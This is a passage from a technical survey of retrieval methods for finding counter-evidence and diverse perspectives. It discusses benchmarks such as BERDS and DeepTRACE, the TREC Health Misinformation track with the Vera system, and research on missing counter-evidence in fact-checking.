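The harmful revisions came from passages about something closely related to the question. When asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977, the system correctly named President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed in its draft. It then found a passage about the government behind the appointment and changed its answer to Indira Gandhi. Another revision replaced the date a town was founded with the date it became a municipality. In both cases the passage was compatible with the draft, but the model wrongly treated it as a contradiction. A rater who saw both passages might have noticed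 the error, but the system shows only its final answer.

Huang and Deng tested whether the draft-based queries helped on 300 questions from HotpotQA. With Claude, the full system raised exact matches from 70.0% to 76.0%. A version that repeated only the original question in the second round also scored 76.0%, and simply asking the model to reconsider gave 74.7%. GPT-5 also showed no benefit from the draft-based queries. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because each question in this version of HotpotQA comes with its own small set of paragraphs, and the first round kept up to ten of those, so a second search had little left to find. Huang and Deng don't report the same comparison for SimpleQA, where the system searched the web.

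### Extra searches and false alarms

The table compares the work required by three approaches and their effects. The first row covers only the PubMed version of the negation system. Searching all three sources would take three extra searches.

| Approach | Extra searches | Extra model calls | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation (Biswas and Uzuner) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 to 2.4 points of accuracy on SciFact | Lower accuracy on political claims |
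| Draft answer (Huang and Deng) | 2 or 3 | 1 | 180 of 4,326 answers corrected | 8 answers spoiled |
| Instruction to seek opposing evidence (Xiao and Yu) | Within the limit of eight searches and openings | Varies | Up to 30 points of accuracy | One model lost 10.5 points |

An answer with many claims can require many searches. Eight claims with five queries each need 40, before any classifier reads the results. A second query doesn't have to oppose the claim. *PASS-FC* (2025), another fact-checking system, sends one precise query and one broad query per claim, which may find counter-evidence just by searching more widely.

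A false alarm becomes more likely as more passages are retrieved. Suppose a claim is true, no passage refutes it, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of passages, independently of one another. If one query returns ten passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With five queries that return 50 different passages, the chance is 92%. Most true claims would then have something in the "against" column, and raters might learn to ignore that column.

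A stricter threshold can offset this, but it usually misses more evidence. If it cuts the share of wrongly flagged passages to 1%, the chance of a false alarm over 50 passages falls back to about 40%. Suppose the classifier now catches 70% of refuting passages, down from 90%, and each query has a 40% chance of finding the one passage that refutes a false claim. A single query with the looser threshold then shows the passage 36% of the time. Five queries with the stricter threshold show it 65% of the time if their chances of finding it are independent. But if the five mostly return the same pages and together have only a 50% chance of finding the passage, they show it 35% of the time, no more often than the single query.

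## Benchmarks of debatable questions: do the results cover more than one view?

Whether power posing raises testosterone is a factual question, but no passage could settle "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", because people who agree on the facts can still weigh the harms and benefits differently. For a question like this, a rater needs a set of documents that covers the main positions.

Relevance can be judged one document at a time, but coverage of different views depends on the whole set. A fifth document may add a lot or nothing, depending on the first four. Ordinary search doesn't account for this. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that combining lexical and dense retrieval, or adding a reranker, improves relevance without controlling the mix of stances.

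### From a fixed pool of arguments to an open search

In *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*, Chen, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) set out an early version of the task and built a dataset for it, Perspectrum. They define a perspective as an opinion for or against a claim, possibly with conditions. One perspective against "animals should have lawful rights" is that animals lack rationality. A system has to pick the relevant perspectives from a pool, label each one as for or against the claim, merge those with the same meaning, and find a paragraph of evidence for each.

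Deciding whether to merge two statements is harder than spotting paraphrases because it depends on the claim being debated. "Zoos are cruel" and "circuses are cruel" (invented examples) make much the same point about using animals for entertainment, but only the first is relevant to whether zoos should close.

Perspectrum has 907 claims from three debate websites, with 11,164 perspectives and 8,092 evidence paragraphs. Crowd workers wrote about 4,500 of the perspectives by paraphrasing others, and web searches supplied about 2,400 more. Debate websites collect arguments for both sides, so the pool is nearly balanced, with 2,627 supporting perspectives and 2,468 opposing ones. This balance makes Perspectrum a poor guide to how well a search would work on the web, where one side may have far more pages than the other.

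Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, replaced the pool with large collections of ordinary text. Their benchmark, BERDS, has 3,208 questions with an average of 2.3 perspectives each. The questions come in roughly equal shares from the ArguAna debates, the debate website Kialo and surveys of Americans. Most have one perspective for and one against, but a few, such as which alternative to Twitter is best, have many more. GPT-4 wrote most of the perspectives. Chen and Choi checked 60 examples by hand and found minor errors in two.

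The study searched three collections, all split into passages of about 100 words. Wikipedia supplied 22 million passages, and Sphere, a snapshot of the web, supplied 906 million. The third collection, Google's first 100 results for each question, supplied about 4,500 passages per question.

### Counting the questions with every side covered

The main measure is MRecall at k. If a question has $m$ listed perspectives, its score is

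$$\text{MRecall@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } k \text{ results cover at least } \min(m,k) \text{ of them} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The benchmark score is the average over all questions. The table shows invented results for three.

| Question | Listed perspectives | Covered by the first five results | MRecall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will ChatGPT do more harm than good? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
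| Should cities ban cars? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| What is the best alternative to Twitter? | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The average is 33%, even though the results cover five of the seven perspectives (71%) and all fifteen documents could be relevant. The all-or-nothing rule suits a rater who worries about hearing only one side of a two-sided question. It is too strict for the Twitter question, where two good suggestions out of three would satisfy most people.

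Matching words isn't enough to tell whether a document contains a perspective, so Chen and Choi trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4's labels. The trained model agreed with Chen and Choi's own labels on 87.6% of 542 document-perspective pairs. That is only slightly above the 83.2% that a model would score by always answering "no", because the document contained the perspective in only 16.8% of pairs. Their figures imply that the trained model found about 60% of the perspectives people found, and that about 64% of its positive labels were right.

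On the 176 pairs that two people labelled, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.56, below the 0.68 for FEVER's annotators. The second person matched the first barely better than the detector did. The judgment is often unclear. For example, an article about students cheating with ChatGPT could be read as containing the view that ChatGPT does more harm than good, or only a reason someone might give for that view.

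These errors both raise and lower the scores. The detector wrongly found a perspective in about 7% of the pairs that lacked it. At that rate, and if errors are independent, it would find a perspective in 30% of five-document sets where no document contains it. It would also miss 40% of the perspectives that appear in only one document. Comparisons between searches are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

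### How often the searches covered every view

The table gives MRecall for the first five results, averaged over the three sources of questions. Contriever and NV-Embed-v2 are dense retrievers, and TART reranks Contriever's first 100 results.

| Search method | Wikipedia | Sphere | Google pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8.2% | 24.7% | 21.6% |
| Contriever | 14.4% | 30.6% | 26.4% |
| TART | 15.4% | 36.0% | 27.6% |
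| NV-Embed-v2 | 17.9% | 39.5% | 35.4% |

The best combination of retriever and corpus, NV-Embed-v2 on Sphere, covered every listed perspective for only about 40% of questions. With Wikipedia as the corpus, the same retriever did so for less than half as many.

With the best combination, 67% of the documents were relevant, meaning they contained at least one listed perspective. If each of five documents independently had a 34% chance of supporting one side of a two-sided question and the same chance of supporting the other, both sides would appear for about 75% of questions. The actual figure is far lower, which suggests that documents returned for the same question tend to support the same side. Some of the gap, though, must come from questions with few relevant documents.

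Chen and Choi also tested whether the collections contained the missing views. They combined the first 100 results from every method except NV-Embed-v2. The combined results covered all the perspectives for 89% of questions on Sphere, 81% on the Google pages and 63% on Wikipedia. They conclude that the web collections contain most of the missing views and that the searches rank them too low. The detector probably inflates these figures, since a few hundred passages give it many chances to find a perspective that isn't there. But its error rate can't be close to the 7% figure on all of those passages, because Wikipedia would then have scored close to 100% too.

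With every retriever, searches that found only one side usually found the supporting one. This may be partly because a yes/no question shares most of its words with text that answers "yes", but the collections may also contain more supporting text.

A further experiment kept the collection fixed and changed the query. Instead of the neutral question, the researchers searched for a statement of one side, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", and then for its opposite. They measured the slant of the results as

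$$\Delta = \frac{p-n}{p}$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the shares of documents that contain the supporting and opposing perspectives. If 30% support and 15% oppose, Δ is 0.5. If the shares are equal, it is 0. On Wikipedia, every retriever's results moved towards whichever side the query stated, and the web collections mostly showed the same pattern. Chen and Choi call this retriever sycophancy. It is another reason for a system to search for the opposite position as well as for its own answer.

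### Making the results more varied

A common remedy is to reorder the results so that each new document differs from those already chosen. Maximal marginal relevance, a method from 1998, picks the next document $D_i$ by the highest value of

$$\lambda \, \text{Sim}_1(D_i, Q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{D_j \in S} \text{Sim}_2(D_i, D_j)$$

The first term is the document's relevance to the query $Q$. The second is its similarity to the closest document in $S$, the set chosen so far, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

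Suppose λ is 0.75 and the first document chosen says that a smoking ban would be easy to enforce. One candidate replies that it would be hard to enforce, with a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.90 to the first document. Another says that a ban would save money, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.50. They score 0.45 and 0.51, so the method picks a second argument for the ban and passes over the reply. (The numbers are invented, but opposing passages do tend to have close vectors.)

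Chen and Choi applied this method to the first 100 results in eight combinations of retriever and collection. MRecall rose in four of them. The largest useful gain was for Contriever on Sphere, from 30.6% to 33.6%. The share of relevant documents fell in all eight. Chen and Choi suggest, plausibly, that documents can differ in meaning without differing in viewpoint.

Query expansion did somewhat better. GPT-4 wrote several possible perspectives on the question without seeing the benchmark's list, and the system searched for each one and took documents from each set of results in turn. MRecall rose in six of the eight combinations, though usually only slightly. BM25 on Wikipedia rose from 8.2% to 10.4%, while Contriever on the Google pages fell from 26.4% to 24.8%.

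Later work has tried representing one question with several vectors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, found that dense retrievers did worse when the documents they needed lay farther apart, since a single query vector can't be close to all of them. They trained a model to produce query vectors in sequence, each depending on the one before. On artificial data it found every target, while a single vector found them all at most 21% of the time. But on two sets of real questions with several factual answers, it improved on the single vector by only 4% and 21% in relative terms. Opposing arguments about the same point already lie close together, so the method might help even less with two-sided debates.

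*MULTI3IR* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) contains about 105,000 questions from the Stack Exchange websites, each with around five perspectives. These are different aspects of a question more than opposing answers. For "Why are so few foods blue?", one perspective is why blue pigments are rare in nature and another is how people perceive blue food. The first ten results from three recent retrievers covered only 22% to 29% of the perspectives, usually because one perspective dominated.

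Using a written description of each perspective as the query raised coverage to between 44% and 57%. The retrievers could find the documents once they had the right query, so the difficulty seems to be working out which perspectives exist. That favours counter-evidence search, where the system already has the position to oppose. The test probably overstates the benefit, though, because Song and colleagues had used the same descriptions to collect the documents.

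Their method, SPIN, adds five learned adjustments to the query partway through the retriever's layers to produce five different query vectors. This raised coverage to between 34% and 38%. Asking a language model to write five queries, much as Chen and Choi had done, helped only one of the three retrievers.

Song and colleagues also tried SPIN on questions from BERDS, where it raised coverage in the first five results from 75.1% to 76.2% with Qwen3-VL and from 53.8% to 59.8% with the weakest retriever. These figures are the average share of perspectives covered, based on documents that people or models had marked in advance, so they measure something different from the earlier 40%. On two-sided questions, an average of 75% could mean that both sides appear for as few as half the questions.

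### One-sided answers from AI search tools

Most people will read the AI-written answer and not the search results behind it. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested public answer engines and deep research tools on 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. The questions were worded to favour one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?". A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the position in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against.

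The table shows August 2025 results for five research tools and GPT-5's ordinary web search. The last column is a rough calculation from the paper's averages, which also cover 135 non-debate questions.

| System | One-sided answers | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 124 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 24 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 7 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 14 |
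| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 5 |

Long answers pass under this definition more easily than short ones, because one opposing sentence among a hundred is enough. An entirely neutral answer fails. Suppose each relevant statement has an independent 2% chance of opposing the question's slant. An answer with three relevant statements would contain no opposing one 94% of the time, compared with 8% for an answer with 124. Much of the difference between Gemini and GPT-5 could therefore come from length. GPT-5's 54.7% is the more worrying result, since its reports had so much room for the other side.

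The rates probably overstate how one-sided the tools would be on neutral questions, because the study used leading ones. Someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels is asking for reasons on one side, and a direct answer will give them. In one example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's research tool gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so at least in that case it was following the user's wording. In the study, people checked the model's ratings of confidence and factual support, but not its for-and-against labels.

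Research tools sounded less certain than Perplexity's ordinary search. Fewer than 20% of the research tools' answers were both one-sided and strongly confident. Over 90% of the ordinary search's answers to debate questions used very confident language, and over 83% were one-sided.

Citing more sources doesn't necessarily add more views. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that an AI overview can display several references and still draw on a narrow range of websites. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, which summarises Reddit discussions. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, which can overrepresent the majority view, although this audit didn't label which side each comment took. Repeating a question also changed the answer, mostly because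 the tool retrieved different discussions, so the results of an audit that asks each question once will partly reflect chance.

### Who decides which perspectives count

A benchmark can penalise a search only for missing views that are on its list. For Perspectrum, the list came from contributors to debate websites, and crowd workers in five English-speaking countries checked that each entry took a clear side. Chen, Khashabi and colleagues, who built it, deliberately left the credibility of sources for others to study. BERDS reduces most questions to yes and no, so a search that returned one argument for each side, repeated five times, would score as well as one that found ten different reasons. *PerSphere* (2024) partly fixes this by listing two opposing claims for each question and several perspectives under each claim.

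Benchmark designers have tried other ways to list perspectives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares OvertonBench, which asks people which perspectives are acceptable, with WildSCOPE, which collects claims from online discussions. OvertonBench's list depends on who is asked, and WildSCOPE's depends on who posts. The paper recommends that benchmarks record which people judged a perspective reasonable, because a list that Americans approved may omit views that are ordinary elsewhere. A system can also build its list from the documents themselves, as *Beyond True or False* (2025) does for disputed claims. This ties every perspective to a source but leaves out any view that no document in the collection expresses.

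Benchmark designers must also decide how much space each view deserves. DeepTRACE requires only that both sides appear. *Super Research* (2026) instead scores a report on whether its certainty and balance of evidence match a prepared reference describing the state of the dispute. This avoids rewarding false balance on settled facts, but whoever prepares the reference decides which facts are settled.

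## A shared test on health questions: ranking helpful documents above harmful ones

Showing both sides is a questionable goal for "Should I apply ice to a burn?", because one answer is right and the other can injure someone. From 2019 to 2022, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of shared search tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a track for questions like this. Research teams searched the same documents on the same topics and submitted ranked lists, called runs. A run did well if it kept correct documents near the top and incorrect ones away from it. A search for counter-evidence must also separate these two groups, but it then shows the reader some of each.

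### From a question to a judged document

The track began as the Decision Track and became the Health Misinformation track in 2020. NIST's *Overview* lists its 2020 coordinators as Charles Clarke, Saira Rizvi and Mark Smucker of the University of Waterloo, Maria Maistro of the University of Copenhagen and Guido Zuccon of the University of Queensland. They worried that people who can't tell correct results from incorrect ones will make bad health decisions. The first year's topics concerned health and COVID-19, and teams searched news articles from January to April 2020. In 2021 and 2022, teams searched more than a billion English web pages collected in April 2019.

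Clarke, Maistro and Smucker use the burn question as their example in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*. The topic includes a short query ("put ice on a burn"), the organisers' answer ("unhelpful") and a link to the health-service page that supports it. Automatic runs could use only the question and the query. Any run that used the answer counted as manual.

NIST's assessors graded each document's usefulness and credibility from 0 to 2. They also marked whether it supported the treatment, advised against it or did neither, and had to do this without consulting the organisers' answer. The organisers then compared each document's position with their answer and gave the document a preference value. The table applies their scale to invented pages.

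| Page | Usefulness | Position | Credibility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns clinic advises against ice | Very useful | Correct | Excellent | 12 |
| Personal blog advises against ice | Useful | Correct | Low | 7 |
| Medical review finds the evidence on ice mixed | Very useful | Neutral | Excellent | 6 |
| Recipe for iced coffee | Not useful | Not judged | Not judged | 0 |
| Personal blog recommends ice | Very useful | Incorrect | Low | −1 |
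| Hospital leaflet recommends ice | Useful | Incorrect | Excellent | −3 |

The hospital leaflet gets the worst value because readers are more likely to trust it. Credibility was not fully separate from correctness, though, because TREC told assessors in its 2021 guidelines that their own opinion of a document's correctness mattered when they judged its credibility. An assessor who wrongly believed that ice soothes burns might have given a page with good advice a lower credibility rating.

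The judging changed in 2022. Assessors graded each document's usefulness and the answer it gave, then compared the best correct documents with each other to pick up to ten favourites (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*). One question that year was "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?" The organisers based their answer, "no", on a page from the WD-40 company's website, so this claim had a published rebuttal.

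Assessors finished 35 of the 50 topics in 2021 and 45 of the 50 in 2022. For 11 of those 80 topics, they found no harmful documents, and the organisers left these out of the results. If an AI system had answered one of those 11 questions correctly, a search for opposing pages would probably have found only false alarms. However, assessors may have missed some harmful pages, because they judged only a small part of the collection.

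### Measuring helpful and harmful results separately

Clarke and colleagues scored runs by compatibility, which measures how closely a run matches an ideal ranking. When documents tie, several rankings are equally ideal, and the run gets its score from the closest one. Clarke and colleagues chose compatibility over nDCG because nDCG would treat the preference values as points, although they give only an order (a 12 isn't twice as good as a 6), and because it would ignore incorrect documents.

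The similarity measure is rank-biased overlap. At each depth $d$, it takes the share of documents that the first $d$ results of the run, $A_d$, have in common with the first $d$ of the ideal ranking, $I_d$. It then averages these shares, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $p$ at each step down the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap I_d|}{d}$$

Each run gets one score against an ideal ranking of helpful documents and another against a ranking of harmful ones, with the most harmful first. The best run has a high helpful score and a low harmful score.

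Suppose the ideal helpful ranking is H1, H2, H3 and the harmful ranking is X1, X2, X3. One search returns H1, X1, H2, and another returns H1, an irrelevant page, then H2. At depths one, two and three, both searches share 1/1, 1/2 and 2/3 of their results with the helpful ranking. With $p$ set to 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. For such a short list, dividing by the sum of the weights replaces multiplying by $1-p$, so both searches have a helpful score of (1 + 0.45 + 0.54)/2.71 = 0.73. The first search also shares 0, 1/2 and 1/3 of its results with the harmful ranking, so its harmful score is 0.27, while the second search's is 0. A measure based only on helpful documents would give both searches the same score.

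The organisers rank runs by the helpful score minus the harmful score. Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022) noticed in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* that a run can get a low harmful score by finding hardly any documents of either kind, which the difference does not show. In their comparison, the run with the lowest harmful score, 0.022, had a helpful score of only 0.006. An empty results page would score zero on both, and its difference of zero would have ranked above 19 of the 41 automatic runs in 2021, including the BM25 baseline.

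### Better searches can return more harmful pages

The table gives baseline and leading runs for the last two years. Topics and judging changed between years, so scores can be compared only within the same year.

| Year | Run | Given the right answer? | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | BM25 | No | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| 2021 | BM25 and a reranker (best automatic run) | No | 0.195 | 0.153 |
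| 2021 | People looking for correct pages | Yes | 0.264 | 0.055 |
| 2021 | Vera with a reranker (best run overall) | Yes | 0.297 | 0.038 |
| 2022 | BM25 | No | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| 2022 | People choosing pages from extracts | No | 0.287 | 0.140 |
| 2022 | Vera with predicted answers (best run) | No | 0.350 | 0.089 |

In 2021, the reranker raised the helpful score by 0.073, but the harmful score also rose slightly. The harmful score rose more in 2022, when a similar reranker raised it from 0.149 to 0.194 and the helpful score from 0.199 to 0.276. A model that learned only to recognise relevance will promote both a page recommending ice for burns and a page warning against it, because both are equally relevant to the question.

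The 2020 results show the same thing. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) reports 13 runs submitted to the main task. All 13 beat the median helpful score of 0.334, but all 13 also had higher, and therefore worse, harmful scores than the median of 0.075. The run with the highest helpful score, 0.414, also had the highest harmful score, 0.149. It found more relevant documents of both kinds, so subtracting its harmful score from its helpful score gives 0.265, close to the 0.259 difference between the two medians.

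Some of the Copenhagen runs used the correct answers, which the organisers supplied that year, to rank incorrect documents lower. Reordering the first 200 results this way reduced the harmful score from 0.145 to 0.109, but also the helpful score from 0.407 to 0.387. The stance classifier was probably too weak. Its developers had trained it on news headlines paired with articles, and it could process only a few hundred words of each page.

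### How Vera uses a predicted answer

*Vera* (2021) introduced the most successful of these systems. *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model* (Pradeep and Lin, 2024) describes the version that won in 2022. BM25 first fetches 1,000 documents, and a reranker called monoT5 then scores each one's relevance to the question. Vera is a stance model of the same type as monoT5, trained on the track's 2019 judgments. For each document, it gives one probability that the document's answer to the question is "yes" ($t$) and another that it is "no" ($f$).

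The system also needs its own answer to the question. In 2021 the team had used the organisers' answers, so its runs counted as manual. In 2022 the organisers withheld them, and the team asked GPT-3, showing it examples from earlier years but no documents about the question. If $s$ is a document's relevance score and $\lambda$ is the weight given to relevance, the final score is

$$\lambda s + (1-\lambda)\times\begin{cases} t-f & \text{if the predicted answer is yes}\\ f-t & \text{if the predicted answer is no}\end{cases}$$

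In an example with invented scores, λ is 0.95, as in the winning run. A page warning against putting ice on burns has a relevance of 0.80, a "yes" probability of 0.05 and a "no" probability of 0.85. A page recommending ice has a relevance of 0.85, a "yes" probability of 0.90 and a "no" probability of 0.05. If the predicted answer is "no", the warning scores 0.80 and the recommendation about 0.77, so the warning moves ahead. If the predicted answer is "yes", the warning scores 0.72 and the recommendation 0.85. The stance part can raise or lower a score by at most 0.05, so it mainly reorders documents that are about equally relevant.

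The system also uses the predicted answer when reranking documents. GPT-3 turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Applying ice does not help a burn", and the reranker compares documents with this statement instead of the question. Chen and Choi found that search results tend to favour whichever side a query states, and that tendency is useful here.

Four runs from 2022 show the effect of each use separately. With the original question and no stance model, the helpful score minus the harmful score was 0.081. Rewriting the question raised the difference to 0.204, and adding the stance model instead raised it by the same amount. Doing both raised it to 0.224. The two methods evidently have much the same effect, and most of the gain comes from having a predicted answer, whichever way it is used.

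Most of GPT-3's predictions were right. It answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly, and averaging its predictions with Vera's raised this to 88%. As Pradeep and Lin improved the predictions further, the search results improved too. (Their scores differ slightly from those in the overview.)

| Source of the predicted answer | Correct answers | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 86% | 0.339 | 0.117 |
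| GPT-3 and Vera | 88% | 0.346 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before it answers | 94% | 0.353 | 0.089 |
| The organisers' answers | 100% | 0.360 | 0.080 |

With 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little. GPT-4's 94% accuracy equals that of a run in which people looked up the answers on Google. Current models would probably do at least as well, although they could have learned the questions and answers in training, since both are now public.

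Predicting the answer from the retrieved documents worked much less well. When Vera averaged its probabilities over the top 50 documents, it was right for only 68% of questions. It predicted "yes" for 48% of the questions whose answer was "no", probably because many web pages recommend treatments that don't work. Zhang and colleagues similarly used a majority vote among retrieved documents. Their best run scored 0.137 for helpful results and 0.095 for harmful ones, the second-best difference among automatic runs in 2021. But one of their rerankers achieved a better difference on its own, without stance information, so the vote may not have helped.

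### When the predicted answer is wrong

Vera ranks pages by whether they support the answer it predicts is correct. If an AI system rightly says that ice is bad for burns and Vera predicts the same, Vera keeps pages recommending ice away from the rater, who doesn't need them. If the AI system wrongly recommends ice and Vera's predictor makes the same mistake, Vera demotes the warnings that would have exposed the error. The answer and the prediction are likely to share mistakes when similar language models produce them.

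The Waterloo team also submitted runs that show the effect of wrong predictions. According to NIST's *Runs*, these runs inverted each of GPT-3's answers, so "yes" became "no". When the stance model alone ordered the results, inverting the answers cut the helpful score from 0.292 to 0.109 and raised the harmful score from 0.097 to 0.279.

These averages understate the damage, because GPT-3 was wrong about 14% of the questions and inversion corrected those answers. Let $a$ be the average helpful score when the predicted answer is right and $b$ the average when it is wrong. If GPT-3's mistakes were spread evenly over the topics, then

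$$0.86a + 0.14b = 0.292 \qquad 0.14a + 0.86b = 0.109$$

This gives about 0.33 for $a$ and 0.07 for $b$. The same calculation gives a harmful score of about 0.06 when the predicted answer is right and 0.31 when it is wrong. On this rough estimate, a wrong prediction almost exactly swaps the helpful and harmful scores. GPT-4's 94% accuracy would make that rarer, but it would not help people whose questions fall in the remaining 6%.

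Even so, some correct pages remain. NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results* reports that, in an inverted run that combined relevance with stance, on average 34% of the first ten results were useful and correct, and 31% were incorrect. A rater who kept reading could still have found the correction, although the most harmful pages tended to come first.

### Searching for both answers

A system for raters could avoid choosing an answer by running Vera twice, once assuming "yes" and once assuming "no", and showing the top results of each search in separate columns. The inverted runs suggest that this could work, since changing the assumed answer was enough to retrieve pages supporting the other side. The track's scoring would penalise this, because every incorrect page in either column could raise the harmful score. That penalty makes sense for someone who just wants to know how to treat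 a burn, but a rater has to compare the evidence, some of which may oppose the organisers' answer.

The 2020 track included a task much closer to counter-evidence search. Teams received each question with its correct answer and had to find every useful document that contradicted that answer. Chaves Lima and colleagues entered 11 runs, and their best ranked documents by how strongly they appeared to disagree with the answer. It had an R-precision of 0.130, compared with a median of 0.098. If 20 documents contradict the answer, R-precision is the share of the first 20 results that are among them. Finding contradicting documents was therefore hard even when the system was given the answer they had to contradict, although current stance classifiers are much better than the one used in 2020.

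The documents in that task were misinformation, but a rater checking a false claim needs the corrections. A researcher could also use the track's judgments to test that case by taking the wrong answer to each question as the claim, treating the correct documents as counter-evidence, and measuring recall for them separately. The TREC (2022) guidelines told assessors to imagine a user looking for documents that support either answer, so the assessors' usefulness grades suit a two-sided search.

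### When medical trials disagree

The track used questions with a single accepted answer, and its scale is poorly suited to documents that report conflicting evidence. In the table of invented pages, the medical review gets a 6 and the personal blog a 7, because any correct document outranks any neutral one. Zhang and colleagues' stance ranking put documents with evidence on both sides even lower. It gave them a fixed score of −2, below documents marked wrong by the vote, so a careful review of conflicting trials could have ranked near the bottom.

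In a systematic review, by contrast, researchers search for all the trials on a question whatever their results, judge the quality of each one, and only then combine the findings to draw a conclusion. If a system instead predicts the answer first and chooses trials to match, the trials it shows will seem to confirm either answer. Suppose five trials of equal size find that a treatment improves a symptom score by 6, 5, 1, 0 and −2 points (invented numbers), an average of 2. A system that predicted "yes" and kept only the two clearly favourable trials would show an average of 5.5. If it predicted "no" and kept the other three, the average would be −0.3.

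Questions like this need a search that looks for both kinds of trial and shows how many there are, how large they were and whom they studied. Wadden and colleagues found mixed evidence for some scientific claims, which suggests that such questions aren't rare.

The shared PubMed test that Sahoo and colleagues entered comes closer to measuring balanced retrieval because it scores contradicting evidence separately. Their system scored low on contradicting evidence, so a rater relying on it would have missed much of that evidence, seen many false alarms, or both.

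## What professional fact-checks show about whether counter-evidence exists

A search can only return counter-evidence that someone has published. Each TREC health question came with a page supporting the right answer, because the organisers needed one to judge documents by. Many false claims that spread online have no such page, but professional fact-checkers still have to refute them, and their articles record how they do it.

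Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, used these articles to count how often a direct contradiction was available. They took 50 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes, two American fact-checking organisations, and worked out what each refutation relied on. They set aside 25 claims that depended on images, scam websites or fake messages, which left 75 that a text search could in principle handle.

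### Why nobody had written that the sharks were safe

One example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Credible outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish a page saying that vaccine production would spare sharks. Fact-checkers instead traced the belief to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

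The table gives the count for each type of refutation. The second column gives an example of each type for the shark claim, and all but the squalene example are hypothetical.

| Reason for rejecting the claim | Version for the shark claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counter-evidence | A page shows that vaccine production kills no sharks | 20 | 27% |
| Faulty reasoning or a misread source | The claim assumes that the vaccines use squalene | 35 | 47% |
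| Unreliable source | The claim began as a joke on a satire site | 14 | 19% |
| No trustworthy support | Nobody can find any evidence for the claim | 5 | 7% |
| Expert opinion alone | A vaccine chemist dismisses the claim | 1 | 1% |

For 49 of the 75 claims (65%), the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from, which Glockner and colleagues call the source guarantee. In another example, people shared a claim that the Dutch were protesting against COVID-19 measures, but the protest was about gas extraction. A news report about a gas protest doesn't contradict the claim unless the reader knows that both describe the same event.

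The shark claim never mentions squalene, so a search using the claim's words is unlikely to return a page about vaccine ingredients. The system would have to identify the claim's dependence on squalene before it could recognise such a page as relevant. A current language model might well suggest the connection if asked why someone would believe the claim, but it would then have to verify that suggestion.

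The 27% figure measures how fact-checkers refuted claims, which isn't quite the same as how often counter-evidence existed. Glockner and colleagues recorded one main strategy per claim, so a direct contradiction may also have existed for some claims refuted through their source. Their counter-evidence category also covers only evidence that makes the claim impossible, so it would leave out a failed replication of power posing.

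Some of the 20 direct refutations, however, required more than finding one passage. One claim was that nobody had thought about illegal immigration until Donald Trump raised it when he announced his candidacy. Refuting it meant finding the date of the announcement, then comparing how often people mentioned the subject before and after. A search for a single opposing passage could easily fail for a claim like this, even though the claim counts as having direct counter-evidence.

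### When the search finds the fact-check itself

When fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, the article supplies counter-evidence that was missing before. A system tested on old claims can then appear to find counter-evidence when it has only found the fact-checkers' answer. This is called leaked evidence, and it makes the test a poor guide to how the system would handle a new claim.

Glockner and colleagues measured leakage in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results. They automatically searched the results for fact-checkers' web addresses and telltale words such as "hoax", and flagged about 70% of 16,244 false claims. They then read a sample of the results themselves, and found leaks for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. These figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the false claims had leaked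 evidence.

The 100 claims that passed the automatic check also show what an ordinary web search returns when it doesn't find an obvious fact-check. Only 15 had refuting evidence that wasn't leaked, even counting evidence against just part of a claim. The results included support for 40 claims. For 35 of them, the supporting page was itself misinformation, and the other five had since become true.

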